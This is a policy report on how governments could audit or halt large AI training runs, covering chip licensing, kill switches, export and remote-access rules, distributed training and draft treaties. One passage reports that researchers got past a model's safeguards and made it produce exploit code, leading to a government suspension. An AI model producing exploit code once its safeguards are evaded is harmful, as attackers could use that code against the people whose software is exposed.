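With offline licensing, a chip stops unless it receives a new licence, so the owner cannot keep it running by unplugging the network cable. The owner can load the licence from a file, so the chip needs no permanent connection. A chip with a kill switch runs until it receives an order to stop, so an owner can defeat a simple kill switch by unplugging the cable.

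The length of the licence determines how much computing an owner can do after deciding to break the rules. With a fresh seven-day licence, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At the same utilisation, 100,000 chips could perform 2.4 × 10^25, so their licence would have to last less than three days to keep them below the threshold. A licence that counts operations sets the same limit however fast a chip is used, but the regulator still has to add up what it has granted to all the chips in a cluster.

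Offline licensing remains a proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten found it in three of eight detailed plans for international AI agreements, and kill switches in four. In 2024, James Petrie published a design that would place the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Scher and Thiergart warned the same year that mechanisms inside chips probably need better protection against tampering, and that most of the verification methods they reviewed required years of research. Ansari cites estimates that tamper-resistant chips would not be widespread before late 2031.

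Older chips are a problem whatever the design. A manufacturer could perhaps add a licence check through a firmware update, but an owner who planned to break the rules would refuse to install it. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate security processor that could be fitted to existing chips. One version could be ready after less than two years of design and testing. Technicians would have to install it at the data centre, which requires the host state's consent.

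### Does a built-in shutdown make chips less secure?

Nvidia's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would help hackers and hostile governments and would undermine trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American design for encrypted telephones that gave officials a way to listen in. Researchers found flaws in it, and it was never widely adopted. The concern applies to AI chips because hospitals, banks and armies may depend on them. An attacker who could switch off every chip of one type would cause far more damage than one who broke into a single data centre.

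Supporters of offline licensing can answer that the chip has no "off" command for a hacker to send. To shut down a data centre, an attacker would have to block new licences until the old ones ran out. The operator would have days or weeks to notice and could collect a licence by another route. Someone who stole the signing key could defeat the rule by issuing false licences to keep illegal chips running, but this would not shut down anyone's chips.

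This answer is weaker for short licences. If a licence lasts only three days, a technical failure at the regulator could cut off thousands of lawful users within that time. The chip's added code may also contain ordinary security flaws, like those researchers have repeatedly found in Intel's and AMD's security features.

A narrower restriction would reduce the damage. The security processor that Scher and Thiergart describe could control which chips may communicate with each other. When a licence lapsed, the processor could block the fast connections between large groups of chips and leave small groups working. A hospital's models would keep running, but a large training run would become very inefficient.

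Better security does not reassure customers who distrust the licence issuer itself. A foreign government may worry less about hackers than about Washington refusing a renewal during a trade dispute. Several governments could share the power to issue licences, for example by requiring valid signatures from any two of three. Then no government could stop the chips, or keep them running, on its own. The drawback is that an agreed cut-off would require two governments to act together.

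The objection is a good reason to reject a universal remote off switch. It is less convincing against a licence that limits only large clusters and leaves time to fix mistakes. But no one has yet shown that such a licence would withstand an attack by a state that has the chip in its own laboratory.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, an American developer, to take a leading AI model offline worldwide, without any government action at a data centre. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June it received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable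 5* (2026) that it disabled the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government therefore ordered the restriction, and Anthropic carried out the suspension. The order came as an "is informed" letter, which the export-control agency BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

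IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) cites an unnamed source familiar with Anthropic who claimed the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. The suspension also covered partner platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available. A developer can therefore switch off a single model, which cloud operators cannot yet do reliably.

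Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed about whether the order was justified. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including competitors', could do the same. A senior official told FOX Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had responded recklessly to the problem.

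On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

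The extent of this power is still unclear. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the model stays on servers in the United States, while users abroad only send it requests. Export law traditionally covers goods, software and information that cross a border, and lawyers can dispute whether access to a service counts. Anthropic complied, so the episode did not settle the question.

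The order restricted the use of a finished model, not a training run. A home state with suitable legal powers could also order a developer to stop training, wherever the chips were. If an American developer were training a model in Malaysia, the US government could order the company to end the job, and its engineers could do so from California. This works only if the developer obeys. It also can't reverse the release of a model's files, because other people can then run their own copies.

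### Voluntary restrictions

In the same month, OpenAI initially limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request. OpenAI said it was complying but that such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit). Based on the known facts, this appears to have been a request rather than a legal order, although OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor.

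Operators sometimes act without government backing. In September 2025 Microsoft relied on its own terms of service to disable some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Some of the storage was in the Netherlands.

Such cases confirm that a company is technically able to stop a customer or a model, but they are poor evidence that a government could make it do so. The company chooses the timing and scope, and it can reverse the decision whenever it likes. An authority assessing whether it can enforce a threshold should count only the cut-offs it could impose on a company that objected.

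### What the EU can do about hardware elsewhere

The European Commission's powers under the AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, apply to a provider wherever its chips are. The Commission can test a model, demand measures to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or require the provider to withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there, so the Commission has someone to deal with.

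If the provider refuses, the maximum fine is 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover below €500 million up to €15 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, which would cost about €14 million at an assumed rental price of €2 an hour. A small company could therefore face a fine about as large as its computing bill. This might not deter a developer with wealthy backers, especially if it expected little revenue from Europe.

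The Commission has no power to order a foreign operator to disconnect a developer, and the AI Act does not let it halt a training run. Its measures also take time because the company has a right to be heard and can go to court, so a month-long run could finish first. The provider would probably end up with a finished model that it is not allowed to offer in Europe. Much of the burden would fall on European customers, who could not use the model while it remained available everywhere else.

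A developer with no plans to sell in the EU has little to fear from this. The threat works best on companies that already have many European customers, and those companies are also the easiest for the Commission to find.

### Which means work in which place?

If a government can stop a run only through people and companies under its own law, or by asking another government for help, its options depend on where the chips are and who operates them.

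| Means of cut-off | Hardware at home | Abroad, domestic operator | Abroad, foreign operator, friendly state | State that refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power or seizing equipment | Yes | Only through the host state | Only through the host state | No |
| Closing a cloud account | Yes | Yes, unless the host state prevents it | Only through the host state or the operator's home state | Only if a domestic operator still works there |
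| Ending updates or repairs | Slow | Slow | Slow, and only if the supplier is domestic | Slow, and others may do the repairs |
| Refusing an export licence | Does not apply | New chips only | New chips only | New chips only, and smuggling weakens it |
| Letting a chip's licence lapse | Future chips | Future chips | Future chips | Future chips, if the owner can't break the mechanism |
| Ordering a domestic developer to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it still has staff or property at home |
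| Barring the developer from the market | Only if it wants customers here | Only if it wants customers here | Only if it wants customers here | Only if it wants customers here |

For most countries, several of these rows are empty. The main chip designers are American, so only the United States could make much use of export licences, repairs or chip licences. American operators also give it unusual reach in the second column. Richardson and colleagues examined data-centre investment that they could link to an American or Chinese operator. American companies accounted for all of it in 26 countries, and Chinese companies did in eight. Only five countries had a mixture: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

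Even the United States often needs help to stop hardware in the third column. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues identified more than $10 billion in projects with no known American or Chinese operator. Export controls can limit what these sites buy next, but to stop a job already running there, the United States would have to persuade the host government or the operator.

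Friendly governments can stop the hardware quickly only if they prepare for it. Suppose the United States discovers on day 20 that a foreign developer is using 10,000 H100s in South Korea for a forbidden run. The Korean authorities have nine days to check the evidence, find a legal basis and order the operator to act. If they have no law against the run, being willing to help won't be enough. An advance agreement could name the office that receives such requests and let it order a temporary pause while it examines the evidence. The operator would keep the checkpoints, so a mistaken pause would delay the developer without destroying the work already done.

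If a state refuses to cooperate, outside governments have almost no way to stop chips that are already installed there and run by a local operator, short of sabotage or military force. If the developer is also local and has no business abroad, their orders and fines have no effect on it either.

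## What happens to enforcement when hardware or workloads move?

A developer that faces a compute rule in one country may be able to continue its work in another. An owner can ship its chips abroad, and a developer can rent chips in another country or divide one training run between several sites. Each kind of movement weakens different audits and cut-offs.

| What moves | Audit it weakens most | Cut-off it weakens most | What a government can still use |
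|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, to another country | Counts of hardware by country | Power cuts by the old host state | Location verification and help from the new host state |
| A developer's work, to rented chips abroad | Export and sales records, which name the buyer but not the user | Refusing export licences to the developer's country | Operators' customer records, and orders to the operator or developer |
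| Parts of one training run, to several sites | Compute accounting by site, and capacity thresholds | An order from any one host state or to any one operator | Totals for each customer, and orders to the developer |

Moving chips takes weeks or months, because the owner has to find a building with enough power and cooling, ship the chips and install them. A developer can move a training run to chips elsewhere in hours, since the unfinished model is only a file.

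### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin mining is the best-measured case of hardware leaving a country after a ban. Miners run computers that race to solve numerical puzzles, and each solution earns new coins. In June 2021 the Chinese government ordered miners to stop. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group, has estimates of each country's share of the network's computing power from September 2019 onwards.

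| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021, before the ban | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021, just after | about 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share was already falling well before the ban, as Rauchs (2021) reported in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. The estimates come from four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the income. The pools told the Centre which countries their members connected from. Together they had about 37% of the network's computing power, and the Centre used their figures to estimate the rest.

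A miner who connects through a server in another country is counted in that country. According to Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021), Germany had 4.5% of world mining in August 2021, although there was little or no evidence that mining had grown that much there. China's rebound to 22.3% in September is also suspicious, because nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), it is more likely that many miners had kept mining in China and hidden their location behind foreign servers until they felt safe enough not to.

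So the zero figure is probably wrong, but the ban still had a large effect. Analysts can estimate the network's total computing power without knowing where the machines are, and that total fell by 38% in June. Since China had 46% of the network in April, most of its machines must have stopped at first. The total had almost fully recovered by 21 December. Mining inside China also grew by about 30% between September and January, although its share of the expanding network fell slightly.

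The miners who moved still faced some government control. Kazakhstan took in many of them and soon had electricity shortages. It raised taxes on mining and acted against unregistered miners, and its share of mining fell. But Kazakhstan took these measures months later and for its own reasons, not to help China enforce its ban.

AI developers would find it harder to copy what the miners did. Chinese miners were used to moving. In 2020, Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% as miners moved machines there for cheap rainy-season hydropower. Mining machines also work almost independently, so a small hidden mine earns its proportional share of the income. The covert miners relied on scattered sites and off-grid electricity. A training cluster needs a fast internal network and a large power supply in one place, and a small cluster is of little use on its own. At 40% utilisation,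 100 H100s would take almost eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

The comparison is less reassuring about workloads. AI servers can be shipped like any other freight, but moving a workload may not require shipping them, because the developer can rent an existing cluster.

### Limits on where cloud companies could put chips

The United States once planned to regulate the location of chips directly. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required export licences for advanced chips in many more countries and limited how many each could receive. BIS would normally have approved applications until a country reached its allocation and refused them afterwards. Close allies would have been exempt, and small orders would not have counted towards the allocations.

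Large cloud companies from the United States and certain allied countries could obtain a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. In return, they would have had to follow the location limits in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025):

- at least 75% of the company's controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries
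- no more than 7% in any other single country
- for American companies, at least 50% in the United States

An American operator with a million controlled chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 outside the United States and the allied countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries, such as Malaysia. To check compliance, BIS would have needed to know how many chips each operator had in each country, which is the first part of a capacity check.

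The limits would have kept most of these companies' chips where the United States or its allies had territorial authority, but they would not have prevented large training runs elsewhere. If those 70,000 chips were H100s running at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about four days and 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days.

The rule also covered finished models. A company would have needed permission to send a closed model's files to many countries if the model was trained with 10^26 operations or more. This could apply even to a model trained abroad, if the chips were American-designed. Without such a restriction, a developer could train a model in an approved country and then run it anywhere. The rule exempted models whose files anyone could download, since nobody could control where those files went.

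In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. BIS warned companies about allowing American chips to train Chinese models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a foreign company that did so against American security interests could be put on the Entity List even if it had not broken an export rule. BIS can choose whether to impose that penalty, whereas the location limits would have applied to every authorised operator.

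BIS never enforced the rule but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. For those 18 months, exporters were unsure which parts of the older rules still applied.

### Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

One unclear case was a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it was located. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide licensing system, which BIS then said it would not enforce. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the result a loophole (FDD, 2026). It reported a surge in purchase orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are located, but acknowledged that nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies bought this way.

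On 31 May 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. But genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the export rules could keep using the chips they had until further notice, so the guidance affected future sales rather than installed chips.

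Controls on who receives AI chips can miss a Chinese developer, who does not have to receive any chips to use them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Companies in China could not buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could lawfully rent time on them in neighbouring countries.

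Several Chinese companies have reportedly turned to data centres abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among those training their latest models in Southeast Asia. The Wall Street Journal had reported in June that engineers from an unnamed Chinese company travelled to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. The Journal also found that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was to use in Jakarta. These reports rely largely on unnamed sources and company documents. Renting chips was not clearly illegal at the time.

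The Jakarta cluster would have had the computing power of roughly 5,700 H100s, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in about 50 days at 40% utilisation, though nothing suggests that INF Tech planned such a run. Accurate hardware counts and sales records would show that the chips were in Indonesia and had an Indonesian buyer. Only the operator's customer records would connect the chips to a developer in Shanghai. Indonesia could shut down the site and Indosat could close the account, but the United States had no direct means of stopping the computation.

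BIS tried to close this gap with its remote-access rule of November 2026. BIS (2026) explained that data centres in third countries must not become a way around the restrictions on shipping chips to China. The Jakarta cluster has more than seven times the computing capacity at which the rule requires a licence.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that begins serving a Chinese company above that level needs permission even if it bought its chips lawfully for other customers. Access through an intermediary also counts. Katten adds that the rule covers customers who train models on behalf of a Chinese company.

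The Vanguard USA reports that the rule exempts Chinese companies' commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what online shops and social media show their users. These systems run on the same chips that train large models, so an operator's list of customers will not show whether the exemption applies. Someone would have to check the work itself, using compute accounting methods.

BIS also maintains that providing Chinese companies with computing power from chips abroad has been forbidden since 2023. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks this as a retroactive ban, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention such services. The claim is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that computing services were not exports. If a court rejected BIS's reading, the United States could be left with control over chip sales but much less control over chip rentals.

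### Bills on remote access

Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could require licences for remote access to controlled chips and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It was still a proposal on 17 November, when Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had been warning customers about it. Reuters could not verify the report.

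Other restrictions have advanced further. Suspicions about the chip buyer Megaspeed and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive led to new demands in Congress for export controls (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act to the annual defence bill. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them. If that act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

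At the start of December, the United States therefore had a remote-access rule in force but not the law that would have given it a firmer basis. Other governments enforcing compute rules would need similar powers over services, because rules that cover only the ownership and shipment of chips don't apply to customers who rent them.

### One training run over several sites

Training a model across distant sites is normally inefficient because the chips have to combine their results after every small step, and a long-distance connection carries far less data than a cluster's internal network. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model and combine the copies only occasionally. Two of the largest openly documented runs of this kind are INTELLECT-1, which the American company Prime Intellect trained in 2024, and Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the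 largest so far.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 83% across three continents, 96% within the United States |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | about 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 94% |

The FLOP figures are six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The last column shows how little time the chips lost while the sites exchanged results. It doesn't reflect that a model trained as many separate copies may also learn less from each operation.

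Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. That was eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 used about 16 months earlier. At that pace, such a run would reach the threshold in early 2028. Two runs are weak evidence for a forecast, but a law written now should probably allow for that possibility.

Companies with their own data centres have already gone much further. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres at once, and OpenAI said the same about GPT-4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither company published its model's size or how much efficiency it lost because of the distance between sites, and both could use fast private connections that most developers don't have. Both runs were lawful, and each had a single well-known developer, so dividing the work did not hide who was responsible.

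Training across linked sites weakens capacity thresholds most. President Biden's revoked order set its reporting threshold at about 100,000 H100s in one data centre. Ten linked sites with 10,000 each would have had the same computing power, but their owners would not have had to report them. If the chips lost 17% of their time to communication, as INTELLECT-1's did at worst, they would need 35 days instead of 29 to perform 10^26 operations, a short delay for a developer who wants to avoid the rule.

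Lowering the threshold can't fully solve this. Covenant-72B's participants contributed servers with eight chips each, and a threshold low enough to catch those would cover practically every AI server. Counting linked sites together, as the remote-access rule does, is a better answer, but someone has to know the sites are linked. That is easier to find out when one company owns every site than when strangers contribute their servers.

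In principle, a training threshold holds up better because splitting a run doesn't reduce its total FLOP, but auditors then have to add up the compute from several sites. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one operator can turn to others. Operators would therefore need a lawful way to tell each other, or a regulator, about refusals.

The effect on cut-offs is similar. Participants in Covenant-72B could join and leave while training continued, so a government that cut the power to one site would have slowed the run without ending it. The surest way to stop such a run is to act against the people who coordinate it. A run with many contributors is also hard to keep secret. At INTELLECT-1's efficiency across continents, performing 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take almost 500 servers with eight H100s each, and any of their owners could report the run to the authorities.

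### Data embassies

Some agreements let hardware sit in one country while another country's law protects what is on it. Since 2018, Estonia has stored copies of its most important government databases in a state-owned data centre in Luxembourg, so that it could keep governing if an attack destroyed the originals. Under a 2017 treaty, Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the building without permission. The arrangement is called a "data embassy" because the protection resembles that of an embassy. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

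Other governments want to attract business this way. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that can keep foreign customers' data in its data centres under the law of the customers' home country. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would let a foreign government run its own site in the kingdom, a company run one under an agreement with that government, or an ordinary provider host foreign customers' data under foreign law. India announced plans for data embassies in its 2023 budget.

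The existing examples in Luxembourg protect backups of government records, which take little computing power. The Saudi draft is more relevant to compute rules because it could apply to large AI sites. If a host state gives up the right to enter a building, it can still measure the power going in, but it can't count the chips or ask the operator for customer records. It also gives up its clearest legal ground for shutting the site down, although it still controls the electricity.

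The guest state, whose law applies inside the building, would take over these tasks. That could work well if it has its own compute rule and is willing to inspect a site abroad. If neither is true, the site would in practice be exempt from both countries' rules. The host could avoid this by keeping a few powers in the agreement, such as the right to count the chips and to demand a halt above a stated threshold. Neither power would require reading the guest's data, which a data embassy is mainly meant to protect.

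### Data centres in orbit

A satellite in orbit is outside every state's territory, but under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers it keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI also makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it. A company can't simply choose a lenient country, as a shipowner often can, because only a launching state may register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. When several states qualify, however, they can agree on which of them registers it.

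So far, there is very little computing capacity in orbit. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025. At 40% utilisation, that chip would need almost 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. In May 2025, China launched the first 12 satellites of a planned 2,800-satellite computing network. Those 12 have a combined speed of about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, comparable to five H100s at most. The larger projects are still plans. Google intends to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the US government for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.

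If plans to put AI chips on satellites succeed, authorities will easily find the hardware, since several countries track satellites by radar, but checking it will be much harder. Inspectors could count and seal the chips before launch, but afterwards they would have to rely on the operator's records and on signals from the satellite. No utility could cut the power, because the satellite would run on solar power. The country where the satellite is registered could order the operator to switch off the chips. Countries with ground stations could block the satellite's communications through them, which would keep a finished model from its users but might not stop a training run already under way.

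## Would rival states accept audits and shutdowns on their own soil?

The host state's power to shut down a site doesn't help if that state is breaking the rule. Suppose the United States and China agree on a training threshold, and the Chinese army then starts a forbidden training run at a secret site. The operator, the police and the power company all answer to Beijing, and American officials can't enter. China would face the same obstacle if the American military started a forbidden run in Nevada.

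A government that expects its rival to break a rule has little reason to follow it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares such situations to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides miss a deal that would benefit both because neither can trust the other to keep it. Reliable verification could make the deal possible. Satellites and spies provide some verification without the rival's consent, but they reveal little about what chips are computing, so each state would have to help prove its own compliance.

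### A treaty that gathers the chips

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before researchers know how to control it. Their paper contains a complete draft treaty to prevent this, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

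A council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, and it could act only if both agreed. A technical body under the council would keep the registers and coordinate inspections.

| What the draft limits | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A new training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any smaller run | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
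| Chips in one place or network | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the first limit of 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it. They limit further training separately because anyone can download many older models and try to improve them.

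The draft relies on chip consolidation, which means bringing nearly all AI chips into a manageable number of monitored sites. It would work roughly like this:

1. Each state has 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, using compulsory reporting, sales records and, if necessary, the police.
2. It gives the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days.
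3. Large data centres stay where they are and keep their owners. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.
4. Inspectors monitor the chips continuously, with cameras, power readings and repeated samples of the declared work.
5. A state that wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval.

Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the technical body's staff would review the training code and data. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site, and those from either country could refuse permission. If the technical body couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, whereas under present laws they would keep running. Inspectors would check that the chips stayed off.

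The draft's first response to a state that refuses is sanctions. As a last resort, it lets members take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on the hardware. Other members promise not to retaliate. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and either hand over its large clusters or destroy them under supervision.

Consolidation makes chips easier to find and disable, but the chips still work. If a state threw the inspectors out of a site with 100,000 H100s, those chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours at 40% utilisation and 10^25 in about three days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and think a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI models, and relies on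 strong monitoring and political will to deter a breakout.

### The "Compute Pause Button"

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general scheme for halting training above a threshold. Hardware would limit what chips can do, for example through a cap on total operations or a licence that expires. Registers would track chips and their users from the factory onwards. Laws would restrict exports and the number of chips that factories make.

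Each place needs someone to set the rule, someone to enforce it, and someone to check afterwards. The paper compares this to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers deduct the tax from wages, and auditors look for evasion. Most of the paper's mechanisms come from Scher and Thiergart's earlier survey, so the two plans share many parts.

The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster as thresholds that regulatory proposals often use. It proposes that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. The panel could lower it whenever a new model matched the performance of earlier models with less compute.

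The MIRI treaty could start with inspectors in data centres, while the pause button depends more on chips that limit themselves. Such chips would be attractive in a rival state because they would stop without help from the local police, but the rival would have to trust whoever issues the licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of the hardware mechanisms in particular are not ready.

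### Lower thresholds and the number of sites

The two plans and the existing laws refer to thresholds from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the smallest cluster of H100s that could reach each threshold within a year at 40% utilisation. The last column shows how many clusters of that size could be made from the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Smallest cluster | Power | Most clusters possible worldwide |
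|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York, Illinois | 8,000 chips | 10 MW | 2,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU; cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 800 chips | 1 MW | 25,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's ban | 80 chips | 100 kW | 250,000 |
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's monitoring | 1 chip | About 1 kW | 20 million |

The real number of sites is far smaller, since most chips are in large data centres. But a state that wants to cheat could split up its chips, and each tenfold cut in the threshold gives it ten times as many possible hiding places. Sites that draw less than about 10 megawatts are already hard to detect by satellite.

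MIRI's 16-chip limit is a compromise. An unregistered cluster of just under 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find sites with 1,000 chips, and expect real difficulty below 100. They also consider inspecting the largest sites first, but that would give states more time to hide the smaller ones.

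The argument for such low thresholds is that algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in two years. A treaty that limited only compute would have to keep lowering its threshold until inspectors had to watch ordinary home computers.

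To prevent this, the MIRI draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Verifying the ban would mean interviewing researchers, tracking their jobs and placing American and Chinese auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, a number they think governments could follow. But they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative to today's methods without anyone noticing.

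A treaty with a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need far fewer inspectors and could leave research unrestricted. But it would also allow most of the models companies have trained so far, so it would do little to address MIRI's fears.

### Proof without giving away secrets

Suppose an intelligence service uses a large AI cluster to search intercepted messages, and foreign inspectors want to confirm that the cluster isn't training a forbidden model. If they count the chips, they learn how much the service can process. A record of the cluster's power use could show when it was busiest, perhaps just before a military operation. If they read the code and data to see what the chips did, they may learn whom the service is watching. A company has a similar worry, because its model's files may be worth billions and the inspectors could come from its main competitors' country.

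Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political obstacle to some agreements. The MIRI draft addresses it by allowing lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. That would make the treaty easier to sign, but a government planning to cheat would choose such a site. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that different treatment could damage the agreement if members see it as unfair.

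Harack and colleagues try to solve the problem under deliberately difficult assumptions. Developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spies use AI for secret work, and treaties have to cover even that work. Their proposal has two parts:

1. States install special-purpose verification devices in each other's data centres.
2. They build a "mutually verified" data centre that can process secret information without exposing it.

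In principle, the devices would record evidence of what the chips did, and the shared centre would check it against the rules. Each government would learn whether the other had complied, but would not see the underlying data. As with network taps, both governments would have to examine the equipment first. For instance, they could make a large batch of devices, let each side take some apart, and install the rest.

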